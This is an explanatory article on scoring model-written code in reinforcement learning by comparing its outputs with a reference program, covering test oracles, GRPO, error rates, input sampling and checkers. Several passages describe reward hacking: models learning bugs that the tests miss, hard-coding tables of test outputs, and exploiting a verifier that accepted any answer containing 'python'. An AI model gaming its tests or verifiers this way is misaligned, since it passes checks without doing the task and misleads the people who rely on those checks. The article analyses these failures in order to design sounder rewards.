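# Rewarding generated code for agreeing with a reference program

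## How a reference program becomes a reward

Developers train large language models to write better computer programs partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes programs like the high scorers more likely. Often somebody already has code that does the job correctly, such as an accepted answer to a programming-contest problem or a slow routine that the model should replace with a faster one. The training system can then score the model's *candidate program* by running it and this trusted *reference program* on the same generated inputs and giving a reward when the outputs agree.

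Software testers have long compared programs in this way, a method called *differential testing*. The reward is appealing mostly for the reasons that led testers to adopt the method, and it also has the difficulties they encountered.

### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the resulting output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of the literature since 1978, defines a *test oracle* as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in the program under test. Computers can produce millions of inputs, but the survey describes automatically judging outputs as a much less well solved problem than automatically generating inputs. Where no oracle exists, a person has to check each output by hand.

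For some programs even that fails. Weyuker called a program "non-testable" when people wrote it to find an answer they didn't have, which leaves nothing to check its output against. In 1981 Davis and Weyuker proposed using a *pseudo-oracle*, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in a different language. The test passes on input $x$ when $f_1(x) = f_2(x)$. The oracle is only "pseudo" because two programs with the same mistake also agree, so the method depends on independent authors making different mistakes. Barr and colleagues group it with two related methods. In N-version programming, several implementations run in parallel and vote on the output, and in regression testing, the previous version of a program serves as the oracle for the next.

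The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of testing a fast multiplication routine. Ordinary multiplication already gives the right answer for any pair of numbers, so the tester can draw $x$ and $y$ at random and check that `fastmult(x, y) == x * y`. They can repeat this as many times as they like, without having to work out each expected answer by hand, such as 6 for 2 × 3.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) is the classic account of the method in heavy use. McKeeman tested C compilers at the computer maker Digital. His system generated C programs, fed each one to several compilers and looked for differences in the results. This used machine time in place of human effort. Much of the work went into the inputs. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so he attached probabilities to the grammar rules of C and generated programs from those. Many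 of these programs still divided by zero or broke the C standard while running. When the results differed, the system therefore regenerated the same test with a check around every arithmetic operation, and threw the test away if a check failed.

He also had to decide what counted as a difference. The system recorded a crash or an endless loop in the compiler under test as a likely bug, but discarded the test if a comparison compiler crashed or looped. If every run finished and the outputs differed, a person looked at the case, and most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers. When agreement is used as a reward, nobody reviews these cases, so training treats every disagreement as though the candidate were at fault.

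Industry still uses this practice. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes engineers at Google running two versions of a program on the same input.

### Training on a verdict

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Earlier training of this kind used a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function that returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for any other. For code, verification normally means running the program on tests.

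A common algorithm for learning from such rewards is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, comes from the DeepSeekMath work. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one task, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive *advantage* $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of eight programs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so those two get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. If all eight pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, as *Rewarding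 the Unlikely* (2025) points out. Tests that are too easy therefore make a task useless for training. If exactly one program passes, its advantage rises to about 2.65, which is useful if the program is correct but harmful if it is wrong and the tests missed the error.

### The reward, step by step

With a reference program to hand, scoring one candidate goes like this.

1. An *input generator*, a program that turns a random seed into a test input, produces inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$.
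2. A *validator* checks each input against the constraints of the task, such as a maximum list length, and the system replaces any input that breaks them. On an illegal input neither program has a right answer to give, so a disagreement there would mean nothing.
3. The system runs both programs on each input in a sandbox, under a time limit. A candidate that crashes or runs out of time fails that input. If the reference does so, there is no expected output, and the sensible course is McKeeman's: drop the test.
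4. The system compares the two outputs. Plain equality is often enough, though McKeeman printed only a few significant digits of decimal numbers so that rounding differences would not swamp the results. A task with several right answers needs a *checker*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable.
5. The candidate earns 1 if all $n$ comparisons succeed, and 0 otherwise.

Writing $C$ for the candidate, $P$ for the reference and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a function that is 1 when the statement in the braces holds and 0 when it does not, the reward is

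$$R_{\text{all}}(C) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{C(x_j) = P(x_j)\}.$$

A single mismatch makes the whole product zero. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard code reward, which is also all-or-nothing but runs over stored pairs of an input $I_j$ and an expected output $O_j$. The reference version replaces $O_j$ with $P(x_j)$.

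A softer variant pays the fraction of inputs on which the programs match:

$$R_{\text{frac}}(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{C(x_j) = P(x_j)\}.$$

Some systems use a test pass rate of this sort, including EffiReasonTrans, a code-translation system covered in the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026). A pass rate is useful because pass/fail feedback is sparse. When all eight candidates in a group fail, an all-or-nothing reward gives each of them zero and produces no update, while the pass rate still separates a program that matches the reference on 18 of 20 inputs from one that matches on 3.

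Rewarding the fraction of matching outputs can give a high score to a program that ignores its input. Suppose a task asks for "yes" or "no" and the correct answer is "no" for nine in ten generated inputs. A program that always prints "no" earns 0.9. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If all the scores in a group lie between 0.88 and 0.90, the program that always prints "no" gets as large an advantage as it would if the scores were widely spread.

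The time limit in step 3 can also add noise to the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a study from Meta, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training. The programs' speed ranking against human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, and the researchers switched to a separate cluster that isolates each run. A pass/fail limit is much less sensitive to timing changes than a ranking, but a program that runs close to the limit may still pass on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one.

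Without a trusted reference, programs can be scored by how often they agree with one another. Xu and colleagues do this by giving a candidate credit on each generated input if its output is the most common one in the group. Over 91% of the programs scoring 0.5 or less failed the hidden tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. But many programs with a perfect score also failed, 44.2% for one model (Qwen3-4B) and 51.9% for a larger one (Qwen3-8B). These figures combine two causes of failure. The majority output can be wrong, or the generated inputs can miss the case that would expose the bug. A correct reference fixes only the first problem.

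### Stored outputs and live ones

Tests can reach a training run in three ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The oldest way to get tests is to write them by hand. A person chooses an input, works out the answer and records both, as with 2 × 3 = 6. Such tests can target known weak points, but they take a lot of work to write, so there are usually few of them.

Alternatively, the tests can be fixed before training begins. A generator produces the inputs, one or more reference programs produce the outputs, and the system stores the pairs as tests. Chambon and colleagues built their correctness tests this way. A language model wrote ten input generators per problem, and they sampled 15 candidate tests from each generator and kept only the tests where human solutions agreed on the output. McKeeman had earlier suggested that developers add generated tests to their permanent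 collection, with the current output as the expected output. He thought this was harmless because a wrong expected output doesn't make a compiler any worse. It may well make a model in training worse, though, because the model is rewarded for reproducing that output.

The remaining arrangement keeps the reference running during training. Each time a candidate needs a score, the generator draws fresh inputs and the reference computes the outputs. McKeeman tested compilers this way, with a new test queued as soon as the last one finished.

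Running the reference live has practical drawbacks. It must stay executable and reasonably fast throughout training, and nobody can inspect the expected outputs beforehand or discard those on which several references disagree. The reward also becomes partly random, since a program with a rare bug may pass on one draw of inputs and fail on the next. It seems wise to give all the candidates in a GRPO group the same draw, because otherwise their advantages will differ partly because of the inputs they received. The benefit is that later draws can catch any bug the generator is able to expose, whereas a bug missed by a stored list of tests goes unpenalized each time the task is repeated.

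Many training datasets store the expected outputs for generated inputs, so "fixed tests" and "a reference program" differ in degree. The same program may produce the expected outputs in both cases. The inputs vary in number, in how well they expose bugs and in how often they change. Several thousand well-chosen stored inputs can easily test code more thoroughly than twenty fresh ones from a generator that rarely produces difficult cases. Whether the inputs are stored or fresh, a sample can miss a bug, with a probability that depends partly on its size.

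### Two kinds of error

A reward of this kind can go wrong in two directions. A *false positive* is a wrong program that receives the reward, and a *false negative* is a correct program that does not. (McKeeman used "false positive" for a difference that turns out to be no bug, which in the language of rewards is a false negative.) Suppose a model writes 100 programs for some task, of which 40 are in fact correct:

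| | Rewarded | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 36 | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Wrong programs | 12 (false positives) | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of rewarded programs that are correct, here 36 of 48, or 75%. *Recall*, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of correct programs that are rewarded, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The *true negative rate* is the share of wrong programs that the tests reject, here 48 of 60, or 80%.

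Precision depends on the model as well as on the tests, and false positives do the most harm on hard tasks. Suppose recall and the true negative rate stay the same, but the task is so hard that only 10 of the 100 programs are correct. Then 9 correct programs and 18 wrong ones receive the reward, and precision drops to 33%. Two-thirds of the programs the model learns from are wrong, even though the tests are as good as before.

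A verifier can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) overlooks the second error when it describes programs that pass verification without being correct as the only failure mode of RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both errors as inevitable and gives each a rate, $\rho_0$ for wrong answers accepted and $\rho_1$ for correct answers rejected. In the table, $\rho_0$ is 0.2 and $\rho_1$ is 0.1. If the errors fell at random, a wrong program would receive an average reward of 0.2 and a correct one 0.9, so training would still favor correct programs, but with a weaker signal.

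Errors from comparing code with a reference program are mostly systematic, though. If a stored list of tests misses a bug, it misses it every time, so a program with that bug earns a full 1 rather than an average of 0.2, and the model can learn the bug as readily as the right behaviour. False negatives can be just as systematic. If the task allows several answers but the system accepts only the reference's, it will reject the same correct programs every time.

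All of these measures require knowing which programs are correct. Barr and colleagues call this the ground truth, and define an oracle as *sound* if everything it accepts is correct (no false positives) and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct (no false negatives). They add that nobody can know the ground truth except in the most trivial cases, so anyone who wants these percentages for a real reward has to find a stand-in. The reference can't be that stand-in, because running it gives the right output only "under the reference assumption", as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) put it in *LLM-Based Test Generation*. Evidence that a program agrees with the reference is different from evidence that it meets the requirement behind the reference.

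### Only the outputs count

Hand-written tests, stored reference outputs and a live reference all check only what a program returns, not how it computes the result. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that compares only the returned list will pass a function that scrambles the original. Testing more inputs won't catch this error unless the comparison also includes the state of the original list afterwards.

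Other rewards examine the code itself. Masud and colleagues use "reference-based" for rewards that compare a candidate with a model answer by wording or syntactic structure, which is nearly the opposite of running a reference program. Such comparisons can mislead because two correct programs may share hardly any lines, and a program with one wrong character can look almost identical to the right answer. Comparing outputs avoids both problems but doesn't measure anything else about the program.

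For example, a pass/fail reward gives a program no credit for being fast, provided it finishes in time. When Chambon and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with this standard reward, a single attempt was both correct and as fast as the quickest 30% of human solutions 13.7% of the time. With speed included in the reward, this rose to 30.9%, while the share of correct programs stayed about the same.

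## What agreement on a sample of inputs proves

A candidate that matches the reference on 100 generated inputs may still differ from it on the next one. How much those 100 matches prove depends on how often the two programs differ and on where the inputs come from. Calculations below without a cited source are simple arithmetic or derivations from the formulas, not published results.

### How often a wrong program passes

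Let $p$ be the *disagreement rate*, the probability that the candidate and the reference give different outputs on one input from the generator. The candidate matches on that input with probability $1-p$. If the generator draws every input independently from the same distribution, these probabilities multiply, and the candidate passes all $n$ inputs with probability

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^n.$$

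With $n = 100$ sampled inputs, a program that differs from the reference on one input in a hundred passes with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. One that differs on one input in a thousand passes about 90% of the time.

| Disagreement rate | Passes 20 inputs | Passes 100 inputs | Passes 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
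| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Bugs much rarer than $1/n$ almost always go undetected, and bugs much more common than that almost never do. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on which inputs are drawn. At $n = 100$, a program with a disagreement rate of 0.7% has about even odds of earning the reward. A program that always agrees with the reference has $p = 0$ and passes every time, whichever inputs are sampled.

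### The rule of three

In practice nobody knows $p$. What the training system sees is $n$ matches and no mismatch, and the formula can be turned round to ask which values of $p$ make that result implausible. Setting the pass probability to 5% and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event never happens in $n$ observations, the interval from 0 to $3/n$ is a 95% confidence interval for its rate. A hundred matches bound the disagreement rate by about 3%, and 3,000 bound it by 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The bound never reaches zero, and no general algorithm can decide whether two programs always agree.

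The 95% means that a program with a disagreement rate above the bound had less than a 5% chance of passing. The share of rewarded programs that meet the bound can still be far below 95% if most candidates are wrong. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 candidates for a hard task are correct, and the other 9,900 each differ from the reference on 3.1% of inputs. Each wrong program has a 4.3% chance of passing 100 inputs, so about 425 of them pass alongside the 100 correct ones. About 81% of the rewarded programs then break the 3% bound.

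Any claim about the programs that pass therefore needs an assumption about all the programs tested. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a study of safety assessment, the assessor chooses a probability distribution over failure rates before testing starts, then updates it using the failure-free tests. In training, the mix of programs the model currently writes determines that starting distribution, which shifts as the model learns.

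More inputs do help with large numbers of candidates, and at a fairly modest price. If $M$ wrong programs each have a disagreement rate of at least $\varepsilon$, the chance that any of them passes is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Keeping this below $\delta$ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

inputs. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 5%, one wrong program requires about 300 inputs and 10,000 wrong programs require about 1,200. But this assumes that nobody wrote the programs with knowledge of the tests, which stops being true once a model trains on the same tests repeatedly.

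### The guarantee belongs to the generator

The disagreement rate $p$ depends on the input generator as well as the two programs, so a different distribution of inputs can give a different $p$ even if neither program changes. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) defines random testing as repeated sampling from a distribution over inputs. Ideally, that distribution reflects the *operational profile*, the mix of inputs the program will receive in use.

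Suppose a function takes two 32-bit integers and must report whether the first is smaller than, larger than or equal to the second. The candidate has no case for equality and reports "larger" instead. Two integers drawn uniformly at random are equal with probability $2^{-32}$, or about one in 4.3 billion. A test of 100,000 random pairs misses the bug with probability 99.998%, and catching it with 95% probability would take about 13 billion pairs. The rule of three correctly bounds the disagreement rate on uniform pairs by 0.003%, and the true rate is far lower. But the program still fails whenever the two integers are equal, which any careful person would test by hand.

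If the generator now copies the first number into the second 5% of the time, the bug goes undetected in 100 draws with probability $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%. The bound on the disagreement rate for ordinary pairs rises only from 3% to about 3.2%, because they still make up 95% of the draws. Equal pairs are tested much less thoroughly, however. A program that mishandles only a third of them still passes 100 draws about 19% of the time.

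*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes failing inputs by the shape they form in the input space, which may be a block, a strip or scattered points. The equality bug is a strip one integer wide along the diagonal of a very large square. Adaptive random testing spreads its inputs evenly over the space, on the theory that failing inputs tend to lie together. That should help with large blocks, but it seems unlikely to help much with a strip this thin, so somebody has to think of testing equal inputs.

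A sample of inputs can also fail to expose a slow program. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the HardTests dataset of contest problems, gives the example of adding up the lengths of the paths from every node to the root in a tree with $n$ nodes. A naive program walks each path edge by edge, which takes time proportional to $nd$, where $d$ is the depth of the tree. Randomly generated trees are shallow, with an expected depth proportional to $\log n$, so the naive program runs quickly on them. On a chain, where each node has at most one child, the depth is $n-1$ and the running time grows with $n^2$. With 100,000 nodes, the program takes very roughly a million steps on a random tree and 5 billion on a chain.

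A random generator will practically never produce the chain. If it attaches each new node to an earlier node picked at random, it makes a chain of just ten nodes once in 362,880 attempts. The naive program's outputs are correct on every tree, so it can fail only by exceeding the time limit, which it does only on certain kinds of tree. This kind of failure is common. Among the incorrect programs in their sample from three language models, He and colleagues found that 30% failed because they ran out of time.

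Discarding inputs also changes the distribution. If the reference is slow and the system drops every input on which the reference times out, the large inputs disappear and slow candidates will look fine. Inputs may also not be independent. Suppose a generator picks ten tree shapes and draws ten sets of edge weights for each. A bug that depends only on the shape then has only ten chances to be caught, not 100. If it affects 1% of shapes, the program passes 90% of the time, instead of the 37% it would with 100 independent shapes.

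### Random and directed inputs

*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) distinguishes two traditions of random testing, one that draws inputs uniformly and one that follows an operational profile. The second is the right choice for estimating how often a program will fail in use. In an example from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), automated testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and nearby terrain for which an aircraft's warning sounds too late. That counterexample shows the failure can happen, but a certification authority also needs to know how often it would happen across the fleet.

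A reward for correct code needs nearly the opposite. A program is wrong if it gives a wrong output on even one legal input, however rare that input is. Filling the input generator with awkward cases is therefore worthwhile if it exposes more wrong programs, even though the results no longer measure everyday reliability. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calculates how many runs a targeted test can save when a bug shows up only on some runs. At a failure rate of 1%, it takes 458 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing the bug, but only 13 if a targeted test raises the failure rate to 30%.

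He and colleagues built their inputs in four ways, moving from general to targeted:

- A language model writes ten small inputs directly.
- The model writes a function that returns random inputs within the task's limits, and the system runs it 20 times.
- For tasks with only a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", the model writes a separate function for each answer instead. This catches the program that always prints "no".
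- The model describes several flawed programs and the situations in which they would fail, then writes a function to produce each situation.

Adding the last kind of input to the others raised average precision from 64.7% to 79.2% on programs from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 91.2% to 93.2% on programs from GPT-4o. Recall fell by less than a point. The additional inputs also made the test sets larger, so better targeting may not account for all of the gain.

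Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, varying the source and the number of inputs separately. Their experiment had no reference program. Instead, they sampled 64 programs per problem, ran them all on the same inputs and chose the program that most often gave the majority output. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the benchmark's own tests led to much better choices than 64 random ones. Adding more random inputs improved the choices only modestly.

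They then trained a model to find inputs on which two candidate programs disagree. It receives a problem and the two programs, runs experiments on them and writes an input generator. Its reward is 1 if the resulting input makes the programs disagree, 0 if they agree and −1 if the input is illegal. With 512 inputs per problem and 64 candidates from a 30-billion-parameter model, the chosen program was correct on 74.5% of the Olympiad problems, against 70.2% with random generators. With candidates from the same 30-billion-parameter model on another benchmark, OJBench, random inputs did slightly better on medium-difficulty problems (82.7% against 80.0%), but the trained model's inputs did better on hard ones (20.7% against 11.9%).

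In one case, the searcher found a list of seven numbers on which two programs gave 159 and 167, although both had passed the benchmark's tests. The second program ignored a rule that only neighbouring elements may be removed together. Ma and colleagues suggest using the same search to compare a candidate with a trusted reference. But the rule of three doesn't apply to such a search. If it finds no difference, the programs may agree or the searcher may be poor, and we can't tell which from the number of attempts.

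### Repeated visits to the same task

A training run usually returns to each task several times, so it matters whether the test inputs stay fixed or are drawn fresh on each visit. Suppose a wrong program disagrees with the reference on 1% of inputs, each test uses 100 inputs, and the model submits the program on all ten visits to the task. If the inputs stay fixed, there is a 37% chance that they miss the bug and the program earns the reward on every visit. Otherwise it never earns it. With fresh inputs, the program has a 37% chance of earning the reward on each visit. It earns about 3.7 rewards on average and has a 0.004% chance of earning all ten, which would require matching the reference on 1,000 inputs in a row.

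A 37% chance of passing gives an average of 3.7 rewards over ten visits, whether the inputs are fixed or fresh. Fresh inputs spread the errors out so that no particular bug goes uncaught permanently, though the typical test is no stricter. A correct program earns 1 every time and this wrong one averages 0.37, so training favors the correct one. Under a fixed list that misses the bug, both programs earn 1 on every visit.

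Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, contrasts these persistent errors with the errors in most studies of noisy rewards, which are redrawn at random and average out over training. In Zhang's small training runs, however, the persistent errors did little measurable harm to accuracy on held-out tasks.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a verifier's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on what the answer contains. Testing on fresh inputs falls somewhere between the two. Its errors are systematic because they favour programs with rare bugs, but it rewards those programs only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues tested something similar on arithmetic problems, using a verifier that accepted answers containing the word "python". When it accepted all such answers,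 training collapsed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, the model learned much more slowly but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model no longer exploited the fault. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, attribute the 50% result to the word giving too little advantage.

This is encouraging for bugs that pass 37% of the time, although a keyword in an arithmetic answer is quite different from a bug in a program. It is less encouraging for rarer bugs. A program that disagrees with the reference on 0.1% of inputs passes 100 fresh inputs 90% of the time, which is higher than the 80% at which training still suffered badly.

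Fixed tests have a further problem, because each reward reveals something about them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied the equivalent problem in machine learning, where researchers test a series of models on the same held-out data and use each result to design the next model. The later models are no longer independent of the data, so their scores can be misleadingly good. One of the paper's bounds shows that if the results have returned $k$ bits of information, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, so the probability of being misled grows by a factor of at most $2^k$.

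Ten visits with eight candidates each return at most 80 bits of pass-or-fail feedback. Under the bound, limiting the chance that the next program passes despite a 1% disagreement rate to 5% requires a stored list of $n$ inputs with $2^{80} \times 0.99^n \le 0.05$, or about 5,800 inputs. With fresh inputs, about 300 are enough. The figure for the stored list is a worst case. Gradient training probably uses the information inefficiently, and the history carries far less than 80 bits when nearly every candidate fails. Rewarding the fraction of matches reveals more than pass or fail, up to 6.7 bits per candidate on a list of 100 inputs.

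Dwork and colleagues' main remedy is to answer through an algorithm that reveals as little as possible and adds carefully measured noise. A simpler remedy is to use a new test set at every step. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) treats this as a baseline and finds that it usually needs a huge number of samples, because the total grows slightly faster than the number of steps. In most of machine learning, somebody has to label those extra samples. A reference program can label each new input with a single run, which makes it practical to use a new test set at every step.

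Fresh inputs also defeat memorised answers. A program can pass a fixed list of tests by containing a table of the inputs and their outputs, which the model may have learned if the tests were public and appeared in its earlier training data. The table is useless against new inputs, provided the generator can produce enough different ones. If it can produce only 50, a program with a table of all 50 will always pass.

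### Why a group should share its inputs

The price of fresh inputs is a noisy reward for programs that are nearly correct. Suppose all eight candidates in a GRPO group behave identically and share a bug with a disagreement rate of 1%. If each faces its own 100 inputs, some will probably pass and others fail. The chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - 0.37^8 - 0.63^8 \approx 97\%.$$

If three pass, they receive an advantage of about 1.29 and the other five about −0.77. Training then reinforces whatever happens to distinguish the three that passed by chance, such as their variable names. If the whole group is tested on one shared draw of inputs, all eight pass or all eight fail, and the group has no effect on training.

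Sharing a sample of inputs also keeps related programs in the right order. Suppose program A fails on 0.5% of inputs, and program B fails on 2%, including all the inputs A fails on. On separate draws, B passes while A fails about 5% of the time. On a shared draw this cannot happen, because B fails on every input that A fails on. If the two bugs are unrelated, sharing does not help, and B still passes while A fails about 5% of the time. This fits *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of economic simulations, which found that reusing random seeds makes comparisons more precise when the outcomes are positively correlated.

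Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, works this out for GRPO-style training of agents whose tools sometimes fail at random. The variance of a reward splits into $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$, which comes from the environment's luck, and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$, which is the rest. For two attempts with rewards $R_i$ and $R_j$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_i - R_j) = \begin{cases} 2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}) & \text{with separate luck,} \\ 2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}} & \text{with shared luck.} \end{cases}$$

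A shared draw improves comparisons between candidates, but it can also make training less steady. If one candidate is correct and seven have the 1% bug, a shared draw misses the bug 37% of the time, and all eight then get the same reward, which gives training nothing to learn from. In a small worked example with a grader that fails 10% of successful attempts, Sakib finds that sharing cuts the variance of reward differences by 9% but makes the variance of the training update 2.2 times as large.

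Sakib's experiments were also mixed. With failing tools, agents trained in groups that shared the same random failures finished 5.1 percentage points higher on average over three runs, but the study missed its preregistered target for learning speed. With a faulty grader, there was no clear difference. That grader rejected correct work at random, whereas fresh inputs change the scores of incorrect programs only, so the results may not apply directly to code. Sharing inputs within a group still looks like the sensible default for code, partly because the reference then runs once per group instead of once per candidate.

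### What a live reference costs

Chambon and colleagues' human-written reference programs took 0.137 seconds on average on the correctness tests, and 0.334 seconds on the larger tests used to rank programs by speed. The final training set had 1,000 problems, so at 100 correctness inputs per problem, computing every expected output once takes about 3.8 hours of processor time. A system with fixed tests does this only once, but a system with a live reference does it on every pass through the problems. Each pass takes about 3.8 hours if the candidates in a group share inputs, and about 30 hours if each of eight candidates gets its own.

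The candidates have to run regardless of where the expected outputs come from. If eight candidates share the same sampled inputs, the reference adds about one run for every eight, or 12.5% more running time if all the programs are similarly fast. The overhead is much larger when the reference is a slow routine that the model is supposed to replace. If it takes 50 times as long as a typical candidate, running it once takes about six times as long as running all eight candidates.

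Fresh inputs do not strictly require a live reference, though. A developer who plans ten visits to each task can compute ten separate batches of 100 tests beforehand and use each batch once. The reference runs exactly as often as it would have done live, and the developer has time to inspect the expected outputs and discard doubtful ones. Storage is hardly an obstacle. Chambon and colleagues' correctness tests have a median size of 36 characters, including both input and output, so a million of them would take up roughly 36 megabytes. The reference has to stay live mainly when the number of visits is unknown or when the inputs depend on the candidate, as they do in Ma and colleagues' search.

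## Where comparing outputs cannot settle equivalence

Some pairs of programs agree on every input anybody has tried, and testing cannot show whether they always will. For example, two programs might each read a whole number $n$. The first checks every even number from 4 up to $n$ and prints 1 if any of them is not the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise. The second always prints 0. Computers have checked the even numbers up to about $4 \times 10^{18}$ without finding an exception, so the outputs match at least that far. Whether they match for every $n$ is Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

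### Why no algorithm decides equivalence

The same trick works with any program in place of the search for primes. Suppose somebody had a procedure that could decide whether any two programs are equivalent. Take an arbitrary program $M$ and an input $w$, and write two new programs:

- $A$ reads a number $n$, runs $M$ on $w$ for $n$ steps, and prints 1 if $M$ has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't.
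- $B$ reads $n$ and prints 0.

If $M$ runs forever on $w$, then $A$ and $B$ agree on every $n$. If $M$ stops after $k$ steps, they differ for every $n \ge k$. The procedure would therefore determine whether $M$ stops on $w$, which is the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves this problem for every program and input, so no algorithm decides equivalence for every pair of programs.

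Both $A$ and $B$ finish on every input, so excluding programs that loop forever doesn't help. Testing $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ will eventually expose a difference if there is one, but no number of matches rules one out.

Equivalence is decidable when there are finitely many inputs and both programs always finish. A circuit without memory that reads 64 bits has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and a computer could try them all, though at a billion a second this would take about 585 years. Equivalence is also decidable in some restricted languages with infinitely many inputs, such as regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text.

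Most tasks used to train models run into more ordinary problems first. Two correct programs can print different output, and a wrong program can match the reference on the tested inputs but fail on others.

### Several right answers

Suppose a task gives two integers $l$ and $r$ and asks for two different integers between them, inclusive, one of which divides the other. For 3 and 12, the reference prints "3 6" and the candidate prints "4 12". Both answers are correct, but comparing them as text rejects the candidate.

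The usual remedy is a checker, a special function that judges the output. In HardTests, He and colleagues normally compare text after removing spaces at the ends of lines, but 25.4% of the contest problems needed a checker. GPT-4o decided which problems needed one and wrote the checkers, so the figure is a language model's estimate. He and colleagues warned GPT-4o that a problem may need a checker even if its statement never mentions multiple answers.

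How much a checker relies on the reference varies with the task. If the answer is a list whose order doesn't matter, the checker can sort both lists and compare them. For the pair of integers, it can test the candidate's answer against the problem statement and ignore the reference's output. A third example from He and colleagues gives a graph with some directed and some undirected edges, and asks for directions for the undirected edges that leave no cycles, or "NO" if none exist. Here the checker uses the reference's output to determine whether a solution exists, then examines the candidate's graph.

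The checker is now part of the reward and can have bugs too. If it confirms only that every printed edge comes from the input and that the printed graph has no cycles, a program can pass by printing "YES" and no edges. The checker also has to confirm that no input edge is missing from the output.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, built tests for about 11,700 contest problems. A language model wrote the input generator and the checker, then revised both after seeing which known solutions the tests misjudged. To measure the checker's effect, the researchers judged the solutions twice, once by matching text and once with the checker. The checker raised the true positive rate on every dataset they compared, because it accepted correct programs that text matching had rejected for printing a different valid answer. It also slightly lowered the true negative rate.

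Part of that fall may have a harmless cause. A program with a bug in some rare case may also print unusual but valid answers elsewhere, so text matching rejects it for the wrong reason. Once a checker accepts those answers, the program is rejected only if a test triggers the bug. Some of the fall may also come from checkers that accept invalid answers, which would be more serious. The published rates don't separate the two causes.

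### Choices the task leaves open

A checker can allow for differences in output only where its author noticed that the task permits them. Suppose a task asks for a list of people sorted by age, and two people are both 30. The reference keeps them in their original order and the candidate swaps them. Liang and colleagues point out that a test that expects one order may reject a valid program if the task never required ties to keep their original order. The same can happen with the wording of an error message or the order of fields in a printed record.

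Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe the problem with three sets of behaviour. Let $\mathcal{B}(T_0)$ be what the existing tests check, $\mathcal{B}(P)$ what the task prompt requires and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ what the reference solution does. For a well-formed task,

$$\mathcal{B}(T_0) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G).$$

The tests check only part of what the task requires, while the reference does everything the task requires and some things the task doesn't require. Plain differential testing compares programs over all of $\mathcal{B}(G)$, so it penalises a candidate for differing from the reference even where the task doesn't require the reference's behaviour.

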